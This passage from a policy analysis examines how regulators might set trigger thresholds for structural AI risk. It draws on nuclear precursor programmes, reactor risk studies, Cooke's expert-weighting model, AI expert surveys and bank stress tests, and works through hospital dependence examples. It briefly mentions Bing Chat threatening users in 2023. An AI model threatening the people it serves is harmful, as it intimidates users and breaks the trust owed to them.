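Nuclear regulators also had few accidents to learn from, and they have partly made up for this by studying precursors, which are smaller events or near misses that share part of the causal path to a crisis. A review committee recommended this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1978. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant.

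The programme starts from event reports that plant operators must file by law. As the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains, reviewers first discard events that meet none of the listed criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. For events that need detailed study, analysts enter the failures that occurred into a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. In most cases they call the event a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

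In 2024 operators filed 165 reports. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), reviewers discarded 141 and found nine precursors among the other 24. They found a tenth, for which the operator had filed no report, through a plant inspection. The table shows five of the more serious events in the programme's history.

| Plant and date | What happened | Chance of core damage |
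|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, March 1975 | An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled the emergency cooling | 40% |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977 | A pressure relief valve stuck open | 0.1% |
| Rancho Seco, March 1978 | Faulty instruments misled operators, and the steam generator boiled dry | 30% |
| Davis-Besse, June 1985 | The plant lost its main water supply, and an operator's error cut off the emergency supply | 1% |
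| Davis-Besse, February 2002 | Inspectors found a degraded reactor vessel head and other faults | 0.6% |

Precursors provide usable numbers even when the record shows no accidents. Ten events that each had a one in 1,000 chance of damaging the reactor core count as roughly a hundredth of an accident. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs a precursor data programme that covers offshore oil and gas, so the idea has spread beyond reactors.

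The method has limits even in the nuclear industry. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk, so an estimate based on a decade of events still depends heavily on those two. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and 18 months later another stuck open at Three Mile Island and contributed to the accident there. Yet the Davis-Besse event has one of the lowest scores on the list of significant precursors, 300 times lower than Rancho Seco's. One accident cannot prove a probability wrong, but regulators who had looked only at the highest scores could have missed the most relevant warning.

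Structural AI risk lacks both of the things the programme relies on. Operators do not have to report near misses, and nobody has a model of how one failure leads to the next in society, like those the NRC has for reactors. An AI incident can show that a path to crisis exists, but not how far society has moved along it.

### Two candidates from AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% after.

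This looks like an early step towards the hospital crisis, in which doctors can no longer do the work when the AI fails. But the study was observational and covered only a few months before and after the introduction of AI, so differences between the two groups of patients might explain part of the drop. It also did not test whether the doctors would recover their skill with practice. Even if AI caused the whole drop, nobody can yet calculate the chance that a drop of six points leads to a crisis, as the NRC could for a stuck valve. The study may be most useful to a regulator as a model for measurement, since hospitals could regularly test how well their doctors perform without AI and watch the trend.

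Employment data are a second candidate. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. Like the credit gap, the estimate depends on the choice of trend. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, which seems early for AI to have been the main cause. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom are obvious alternatives.

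Other studies find effects on different groups and outcomes. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that among graduates whose degrees most expose them to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, studied 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for the investment firm Apollo. They found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the occupations that use AI most, concentrated among the lowest earners. Both results could be true, since a drop in graduate hiring might be too small to detect in an occupation's total employment. Regulators can't yet tell from these two studies which measure to watch.

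It is also unclear what the missing jobs would be a precursor of, since people without jobs might keep their influence over society through votes or savings. The path to harm through training is more direct, because firms that stop hiring junior staff will eventually run short of senior staff who can take over when an AI system fails. A count of trainees in critical occupations would therefore be a better precursor than a count of all white-collar jobs.

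With so few events in any one field, regulators might pool data from hospitals, banks and software firms, much as the Basel Committee pooled data from different countries. However, the Committee had a common measure and evidence that a given threshold performed similarly in different countries. A missed adenoma and a failed payment have no common unit. One possible measure is the time people need to resume a task without AI, divided by the time the sector can survive without the task. A hospital that needs two weeks to resume reading scans but can cope for only three days would score about 4.7. This might make sectors comparable, but regulators would still need data on failures in several sectors to check that similar scores lead to similar harm.

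### Waiting also sets a threshold

Until a government sets a trigger level, the safeguard cannot take effect, just as if the level were infinitely high. Waiting for evidence therefore amounts to choosing an extremely lax threshold. Casper and colleagues add that the evidence will be slow to arrive and biased when it does. Companies disclose selectively; for example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, so slow social harm gets less attention.

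They point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay rules in the past, as the tobacco industry did in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry did in the 1980s. They also say that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. Those affiliations are a reason to examine the article's argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

History also supports the objection. Behrens and Özcan observe in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that several dangerous industries adopted thresholds surprisingly late, often only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several failures, including that of the Teton Dam in 1976. Experts had recommended analysing the precursors of nuclear accidents before Three Mile Island, but the NRC set up its precursor programme only afterwards. The same sequence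 might not be possible with gradual disempowerment, because if the loss of influence is irreversible, it will be too late to act on the evidence that the disaster provides.

Defenders of the evidence-first view have good replies. People easily remember rules that came too late, but nobody keeps a list of feared disasters that never happened. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. By the 1960s there was already substantial evidence that smoking was harmful, which the industry disputed, whereas most of the evidence on AI dependence does not exist yet. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for action, in the form of incident reporting, monitoring, and a blueprint that matches policies to different conditions in society. Such a blueprint would be a trigger rule whose thresholds have not yet been set. Casper and colleagues agree with these goals but consider them too vague to act on.

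The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by making them register a model or document its risks. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules at once. A badly chosen threshold for registration makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Mandatory human sign-off in every hospital would be far more burdensome, so the evidence-first view is most persuasive for safeguards of that kind.

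Even there, the view is persuasive only if somebody is collecting the evidence, and the two state laws don't provide for that on structural risk. Defenders would also need to say how much evidence would be enough to end the wait. Otherwise they could still argue for waiting after ten quiet years, just as they could after four. California's annual review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not which harms they must report. New York's regulator can recommend any change to that state's law in its annual report, first due in January 2028.

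## The view that experts can supply the missing numbers

A regulator who does not want to wait for a crisis can ask people who understand how one would unfold. Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining, testing and combining their probability judgments. The best argument for it is that experts often understand the parts of a disaster that nobody has seen as a whole. For example, no country has lost the AI system that reads its hospital scans, but network engineers know how often large suppliers fail, hospital managers know whether a second supplier could step in, and radiologists know how long it takes to get back into practice at reading scans themselves.

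Suppose experts estimate a 1 in 50 chance each year that the supplier fails for over a week, a 1 in 2 chance that no other supplier can take over, and a 1 in 5 chance that staff cannot resume the work in time. Multiplying these gives a crisis risk of 1 in 500 a year. Only the last chance depends much on how far hospitals rely on AI, so it is useful for setting a trigger. If a government will tolerate a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, that chance has to stay below 1 in 10. The threshold is then the share of unreviewed scans at which experts expect it to reach 1 in 10.

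### How engineers estimated the chance of a core melt

The best-known estimate of this kind is the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. It covered core melts, accidents in which a reactor's fuel overheats, melts and may release large amounts of radioactivity. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. By the formula used earlier for quiet years, that record could rule out only a chance above about 1.5% per reactor per year.

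As Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen proposed calculating the chances of very many chains of component failures. His team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The team had failure records for pumps, pipes and valves, so it could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if no such system had ever failed.

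If a cooling system has two pumps that each fail independently once in 100 uses, both will fail together once in 10,000 uses. If a flood also disables both pumps once in 1,000 uses, the system fails about once in 900 uses, eleven times as often. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to the same flood a common-cause failure, and such failures are the main weakness of the method.

The study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, about 300 times lower than the lowest rate the accident-free record could establish. Its summary gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, which implies a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

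Critics attacked the calculations, and the NRC appointed a review group that included past critics and past defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound. They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. The study had given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, which pushed the estimate up, and had treated common-cause failures inadequately, which may have pushed it down. They were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed, and they pointed out that no tree can include every path to an accident.

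*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply by the consultancy Science Applications, Inc., drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13, but argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. In a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International, the NRC said it did not regard the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable.

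The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which melted part of the reactor's core, resulted from a combination of a routine disturbance, a small loss of coolant and operators' errors. The study had named all three as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect that finding. The study was therefore useful for identifying dangers, even though its overall estimate of risk was disputed.

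Later accidents also allow a rough check on the number. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, most of them in light-water reactors, the type the study covered. At a rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, that experience should have produced at most about one core melt. Four large light-water reactors have melted, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima in 2011. (Chernobyl had a different design.) At that rate, the chance of four or more melts would be about 2%. But a single tsunami caused the three at Fukushima. If they are counted as one accident, the total is two, and the chance of two or more would be about 26%.

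So the estimate was probably too low, with the observed rate near the pessimistic end of the stated range. That is a respectable result for an estimate that engineers made with no accidents to learn from. The industry's suggestion that the true risk was far below the estimate looks much worse in hindsight. Fukushima also combined an earthquake with a common-cause failure, both of which the review group had worried about.

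The same problem arises with dependence on AI. A cyberattack that disables a hospital's AI supplier might also disable the second supplier. If it always did, the crisis risk in the hospital example would double to 1 in 250. Experts who estimated each part separately could all be right and still miss this.

Decomposition works much better for a sudden outage than for a gradual loss of influence with no clear date. Lewis and colleagues noted that real valves sometimes leak instead of failing outright, which a diagram of yes-or-no branches represents poorly. Gradual disempowerment would consist almost entirely of such partial failures.

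### Cooke's classical model

A regulator can use decomposition to identify the numbers it needs, but not to decide whose estimates to trust. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke set out the classical model, a method for testing experts before combining their answers.

For each question, an expert gives three values. The true answer should have a 5% chance of lying below the lowest value, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the highest. Some are seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, but the experts do not know. In the hospital case, a seed question might be how long a particular hospital took to recover from its last computer outage.

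The three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *pᵢ* stands for these expected shares and *sᵢ* for the shares that the expert achieved on the seed questions, the mismatch is

*I* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. For *N* seed questions it is approximately

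calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* × *I*)

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor excuse.

Experts could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information. For each question, the organisers take the whole span of the panel's answers, plus a small margin, and calculate the share *rᵢ* of it that each of the expert's intervals covers. The information score is the average over the questions of

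Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *rᵢ*)

An expert's information score is higher when their ranges are narrower. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

In the invented example below, three experts answer ten seed questions and then estimate a danger point. The danger point is the largest share of scans a hospital can let AI read without human review and still resume the work in time if it loses the system. The information scores are assumed, and the calibration cut-off is 0.05.

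| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed answers in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 4, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.002 | 0.31 |
| Information score | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Weight | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Danger point: 5%, 50% and 95% values | 20, 45, 80 | 60, 65, 70 | 10, 30, 60 |

Six of the ten true answers fell outside Expert B's 90% ranges, although B sounds the most certain of the three. The model gives B no weight and combines the other two experts' estimates. If each expert's probability is spread evenly between the stated values, the pooled distribution has a median of 42% and a 90% range from 13% to 79%.

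To turn this range into a threshold, the regulator has to decide how much risk of a late warning to accept. A regulator who accepts a one in ten chance that the danger starts below the trigger would set it at 19%, and one who accepts an even chance would set it at 42%. The trigger also has to be lower to leave time to respond. If the unreviewed share grows by 5 percentage points a year and retraining staff takes a year, a trigger of 19% has to become 14%.

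With equal weights for all three experts, the median would rise from 42% to 53%, but the cautious trigger would fall only from 19% to 18%, because experts A and C supply nearly all of the low estimates under either weighting. The weights matter most to a regulator who would otherwise have relied on expert B alone and set the trigger at 61%.

### What experts have estimated about AI

Most AI studies have used some version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own over several rounds. This clears up misunderstandings and limits the influence of senior people. But the experts may agree at the end because they persuaded one another, and the method does not test whether they are right.

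Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of an AI model. The study used a modified Delphi procedure called IDEA, in which experts discuss their estimates without having to agree. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. They then saw five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each, estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest the model could solve.

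The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people's answers because they had misread the question. On the easiest task, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after the discussion, close to everyone else's. The figures alone don't show whether the discussion corrected a mistake or produced conformity.

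The experts worked in two groups, whose final estimates on the fourth task were 55–60% and 33%. The first group thought that a model with such skills would greatly help criminals who lacked them, while the second thought that tidy test problems revealed little about real attacks, which are messier. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter in the real world. Regulators of structural risk would face the same problem, since experts could agree on how many scans go unreviewed and still disagree about what that means for a hospital's ability to recover.

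The study covers one step of a six-part cyberattack scenario and does not address structural risk, but its design would transfer well. A regulator could replace the hacking tasks with levels of dependence on AI and ask experts how likely a hospital would be to recover in time if AI read 20%, 40% or 60% of its scans without review. However, the number of estimates would grow quickly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies a similar approach to complete risk models, which often contain tens of parameters. A model with 30 parameters, each estimated at five levels of capability, would require 150 estimates from every expert in each of two rounds.

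The largest of these studies does include structural risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts who knew the area divided 100 points among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy.

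The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. Several of these risks are structural, including the concentration of power, with an average estimate of 18%, and competitive races between developers, with 17%. The average estimate for inequality and unemployment was 11% even with practical, cost-effective safeguards.

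Outcomes counted as "catastrophic" can differ greatly in severity, since the term includes a loss of $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. They also expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated, so readers cannot combine the 18 figures as if the risks were independent. Doing so would imply at least an 85% chance of some catastrophe.

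The category closest to dependence, overreliance and unsafe use, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when the experts named their top concerns. They may have thought it common but mild. The scale may also have measured it badly, since the paper acknowledges that its levels are easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change. Either way, the study estimates how likely harm is overall. Setting a trigger requires knowing the level of dependence at which harm becomes likely, which the experts were not asked to estimate.

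In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how governments and companies should set thresholds, but not what the values should be. The researchers, from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sent the survey to 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

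| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds hard to set | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
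| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were only lukewarm about relying on expert opinion, which scored about the same as borrowing thresholds from other industries (0.61). The questions mostly concerned AI models, but the respondents agreed that other types of threshold should exist too. In a public consultation alongside the survey, 14 of the 45 participants suggested thresholds based on how people deploy a system or how many people it reaches, and five suggested thresholds based on economic impact. These ideas relate more closely to structural risk than anything in the main questionnaire, but nobody proposed numbers for them.

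### How well forecasters have done on AI

Cooke's model assumes that people who do well on seed questions will also do well on the question that matters. His weights have mostly outperformed equal weights in tests that score experts on some seed questions and check their pooled answers on the rest. But the questions used for checking resemble the ones used for scoring. A radiologist who knows how long last year's outages lasted may have no special insight into a national failure.

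Lewis and colleagues used horse racing as an example of judgment working well. Over the long run, the odds at the start of a race match the results very closely. But people who set odds see the results of thousands of races, while experts on an unprecedented crisis get no such feedback.

The most direct evidence for AI comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It included 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

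In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's shorter-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%.

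The experts did better on these questions, so a scheme like Cooke's would give them more weight on AI progress. But it would not settle the disagreement about extinction, because the institute found no relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

The errors also matter for lead time. If experts expect unreviewed scans to rise by 5 points a year and the true rise is 15, they would set the trigger in the hospital example at 14% when it should be 4%. A panel that underestimates progress as the tournament's forecasters did would set its triggers too high.

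A larger panel would help less than its size suggests, because experts read the same research and can share the same blind spots. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* of them is worth only

1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*]

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 272 is worth about two. With a correlation of 0.1, it is worth about ten. Nobody knows the right value for AI, but the formula suggests that a few people with different knowledge would add more than another hundred AI researchers. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, about two thirds of the experts who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations. A panel on hospital dependence would need radiologists, hospital managers and people who have run a department through an outage.

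Employers may also influence answers. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, private-sector respondents tended to disagree that training compute should decide which systems get further scrutiny, with an average of −0.17, compared with 0.79 among the other respondents. If such a difference came from interests rather than ignorance, seed questions would do little to expose it.

### Publishing the disagreement

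Defenders of elicitation reply that the alternative is usually also judgment, but harder to inspect. An official who sets a trigger at 20% without a formal procedure is still relying on expert judgment, but without seed questions to test it or a stated range. Even the Basel economists, who had dozens of crises to study, used judgment when they required an indicator to predict two thirds of them.

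They can also answer the charge of false precision by publishing the range along with the number. The review of the reactor study supports them, since its firmest criticism was that the study understated its uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues still wanted the NRC to use the method more widely, to rank dangers and set bounds where data were thin, provided it stated the limits of its knowledge. AI regulators could likewise trust experts more on which indicators to watch than on exact trigger levels.

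A regulator can still act on a wide range, because a rule can have more than one trigger. In the hospital example, a regulator could require recovery drills once the unreviewed share reached 19%, and human sign-off once it reached 42%. The drills would cost much less than the sign-off, so a false alarm at the lower level would do less harm. Recovery times from the drills would also give the next panel new seed questions, which might narrow its range.

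Publishing a range helps less when the experts disagree widely. Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), had people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical examine each other's arguments for weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, and a range that wide could justify almost any trigger. The participants also looked for developments before 2030 that might bring the two groups closer, but the best one they found would have closed only a small part of the gap.

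## The view that scenarios can replace history

People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still agree on what it would do. One expert might put the chance of losing a country's hospital AI at 1 in 50 a year and another at 1 in 5,000, yet they could work out together how many scans would go unread. A stress test assumes that something bad has happened and calculates the damage, so nobody has to estimate the odds. On this view, regulators could use such scenarios to set trigger levels for AI without waiting for a crisis. Bank regulators have the most experience with stress tests, but their scenarios rely on history more than one might expect.

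### How the Federal Reserve writes a recession

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets against an imaginary recession. Its *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* explains that in the crisis of 2007–09, investors lost confidence in banks whose capital was still above the legal minimum, because they saw the published ratios as lagging indicators. The Fed therefore wanted to know how much capital a bank would have left after a few bad years.

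It writes two scenarios for each test. The baseline follows the consensus of professional forecasters. The "severely adverse" scenario reflects conditions in American recessions since the Second World War. Each scenario gives the path of GDP, house prices, interest rates and other variables over at least 13 quarters.

In its stress-test scenarios, the Federal Reserve first sets a path for unemployment, then chooses matching paths for other measures of economic activity. Under its *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019), unemployment rises by 3 to 5 percentage points, typically about 4, and in most cases reaches at least 10%. The table compares the 3-to-5-point range with five recessions, using quarterly averages from official statistics.

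| Recession | Unemployment at the start (%) | Peak (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| 1973–75 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
| 1981–82 | 7.4 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| 2007–09 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| 2020 | 3.6 | 13.0 | 9.4 |

The range closely fits the first four recessions, which the Fed could study when it published its framework in 2013. The pandemic recession of 2020 was almost twice as bad as the top of the range. Yet the large banks came through it well, partly because the government sent a lot of money to households and firms. The historical pattern was therefore a poor guide to both the size of the shock and its effect on banks, although the two errors partly cancelled out.

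The 10% floor makes the test harsher in good times. In this year's scenario from the Federal Reserve (2026), unemployment starts at about 4.5%, so it has to rise by nearly 5.5 points to reach a peak of 10%, which is more than the usual maximum rise of 5 points. The 2019 rule for house prices works similarly. The ratio of house prices to income falls by 25% or to its low point in the Great Recession, whichever is the larger fall. A housing boom therefore makes the scenario harsher when banks feel safest. An AI regulator could similarly assume longer outages after years in which AI systems had been unusually reliable.

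The Fed also considered measuring house prices against their long-term trend. It preferred the ratio of house prices to income, which has no apparent trend, because trends are hard to estimate, and it cited Edge and Meisenzahl's criticism of the credit gap. Most measures of dependence on AI are likely to rise for years, so AI regulators may not have a comparable measure without a trend.

### From a projected loss to a requirement

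The Fed turns the result of the test into a rule through the stress capital buffer, an amount of capital that each bank must hold above its minimum. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the calculation, with every term as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

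Suppose a bank starts with a ratio of 12%, falls to 9.2% in the imaginary recession and plans dividends worth 0.6%. Its buffer is 3.4%. If the Fed had chosen a harsher recession that reduced the ratio to 8.2%, the buffer would be 4.4%. Whoever chooses the severity of the scenario therefore strongly influences the requirement.

As Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, the Fed's board voted 6–1 on 30 September to seek public comment on its stress test scenarios and models every year, and to average each bank's results over two years. The current policy statement keeps the approach based on past recessions. It also provides for two sudden market shocks for banks with large trading businesses, with only the more damaging shock counting for each bank.

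### Scenarios for events without a precedent

The Fed wrote in 2019 that plausible scenarios are "not limited to those that have already occurred". It has added risks such as a sharp slowdown in China to its recession scenarios, and one member of the public suggested a war with North Korea. These are additions to a familiar kind of recession, but climate change required regulators to write scenarios for conditions that no modern bank has experienced.

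The Bank of England's 2021 climate exercise gave large banks and insurers three scenarios, each lasting 30 years. In the first, governments tightened climate policy at once. In the second, they waited until 2031 and then had to act abruptly. In the third, they adopted no new policies, and warming reached 3.3°C. Much of the physical damage in the third scenario would occur after 2050, so the Bank moved it forward into the 30-year period. The firms estimated their losses under each scenario, but the Bank did not use the results to set capital requirements.

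This design suits a slow loss of human ability better than a recession scenario does, because it covers decades and varies when governments act. A health ministry could write one scenario in which hospitals keep training radiologists at today's rate, another in which they stop for ten years and then restart, and a third in which they never restart. Comparing how long hospitals would take to resume reading scans in each case would show how much a delay slows recovery.

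Climate scenarios can also depend heavily on a single estimate. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, publishes the scenarios that many of them use. In 2024 it adopted an estimate of economic damage from a paper in *Nature* by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz. Critics then found that faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan, had strongly affected the result. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss of world income by 2100 under high emissions fell from about 62% to 23%. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025.

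Climate modellers had this problem even though they have physics and long temperature records. People who write scenarios about dependence on AI have neither, so they should expect their damage estimates to be at least as fragile.

### What financial authorities are testing for AI

Financial authorities have begun to include AI in their exercises, mainly because of hacking. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, wrote to G20 finance officials. He warned that the most advanced models could make cyberattacks faster, cheaper and easier to carry out at scale, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026).

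The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* includes the most concrete plan. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank will add a scenario about advanced AI to its 2027 test of operational resilience, which examines how firms respond to disruption and restore their services. In October an industry group simulated the loss of a global cloud provider. In December the financial authorities will practise coordinating their response to several AI incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

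The G7 countries may hold a joint exercise. Kommersant's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026), relaying a report in the *Financial Times*, says that their finance ministers discussed simulated AI attacks on the largest banks when they met in Bangkok in October. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said they had agreed to hold an exercise.

Regulators are also considering market shocks. The Bank's current exercise on private markets includes a fall in the value of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank is considering turmoil caused by AI for its next such exercise but has not decided. One worry is that trading agents built on similar models would all sell at once. Another is the amount of borrowing to finance AI. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing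 Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that large technology firms will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

All these exercises concern cyber disruption or market shocks. None covers gradual disempowerment, and none tests whether people could still do the work if AI were unavailable for months. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) comes a little closer when it warns of heavy reliance on a few outside suppliers, but that warning is also about operational failure.

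The operational tests could still be useful for assessing structural risk, because they require firms to work out how long they need to restore a service. At present a bank could pass by switching to a backup system that also runs on AI. If the scenario made every AI supplier unavailable for a month, the bank would have to find out how many payments its staff could check and how many loans they could assess without AI. That would provide a measure of recovery time, which no public source now does.

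### Working back from an unacceptable outcome

A reverse stress test starts from an unacceptable outcome and works back to the conditions that would produce it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts from a shock and calculates the damage. Since 2010, British regulators have required banks to run reverse stress tests to identify what would make their business unviable. They also require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption the service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable. Firms can set this limit without a record of past crises.

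The same reasoning can produce a trigger level for dependence on AI. In the invented example below, dependence means the share of a hospital's scans that AI reads without human review.

Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 scans a day, of which 300 are urgent. The unacceptable outcome is an urgent scan that nobody reads on the day of an outage. If the hospital employs just enough radiologists for the scans that people normally review, they can cover all 300 urgent scans as long as AI normally reads no more than 700 alone, so the limit is 70%. If the radiologists could work 20% faster in an emergency, the hospital would need only enough of them to review 250 scans on a normal day, and the limit would be 75%. The hospital can measure both the number of urgent scans and the speed of its radiologists today.

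The trigger has to be below this limit to leave enough lead time, just as the Basel Committee wanted two to three years' warning. The calculation is

trigger = limit − (growth rate × time needed to respond) − measurement margin

If dependence grows by 5 percentage points a year, rebuilding human capacity takes three years and the measurements could be 5 points too low, then

trigger = 70 − (5 × 3) − 5 = 50%

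When the indicator reads 50%, the true figure could be 55%. Three more years of growth would take it to 70% just as the newly trained staff were ready. Only the growth rate differs in the next table.

| Growth in dependence (points a year) | Trigger |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 15 | 20% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 25 | None (the formula gives −10%) |

Each extra point of growth lowers the trigger by three points. If growth exceeds about 22 points a year, no trigger is usable, because even a hospital that had just started using AI could pass the limit before it had retrained anyone. Such a hospital would have to keep its radiologists from the beginning.

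Assuming a steady growth rate is itself risky. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and fastest around the halfway point. Suppose the regulator measured growth of 5 points a year when dependence was 10%. On a standard S-curve (the logistic function) fitted to that measurement, dependence would rise from 26% to 65% in three years, so the trigger should be 26% rather than the 50% given by the simple formula. With a trigger of 50%, dependence could pass the limit in about 18 months, half the time needed to respond.

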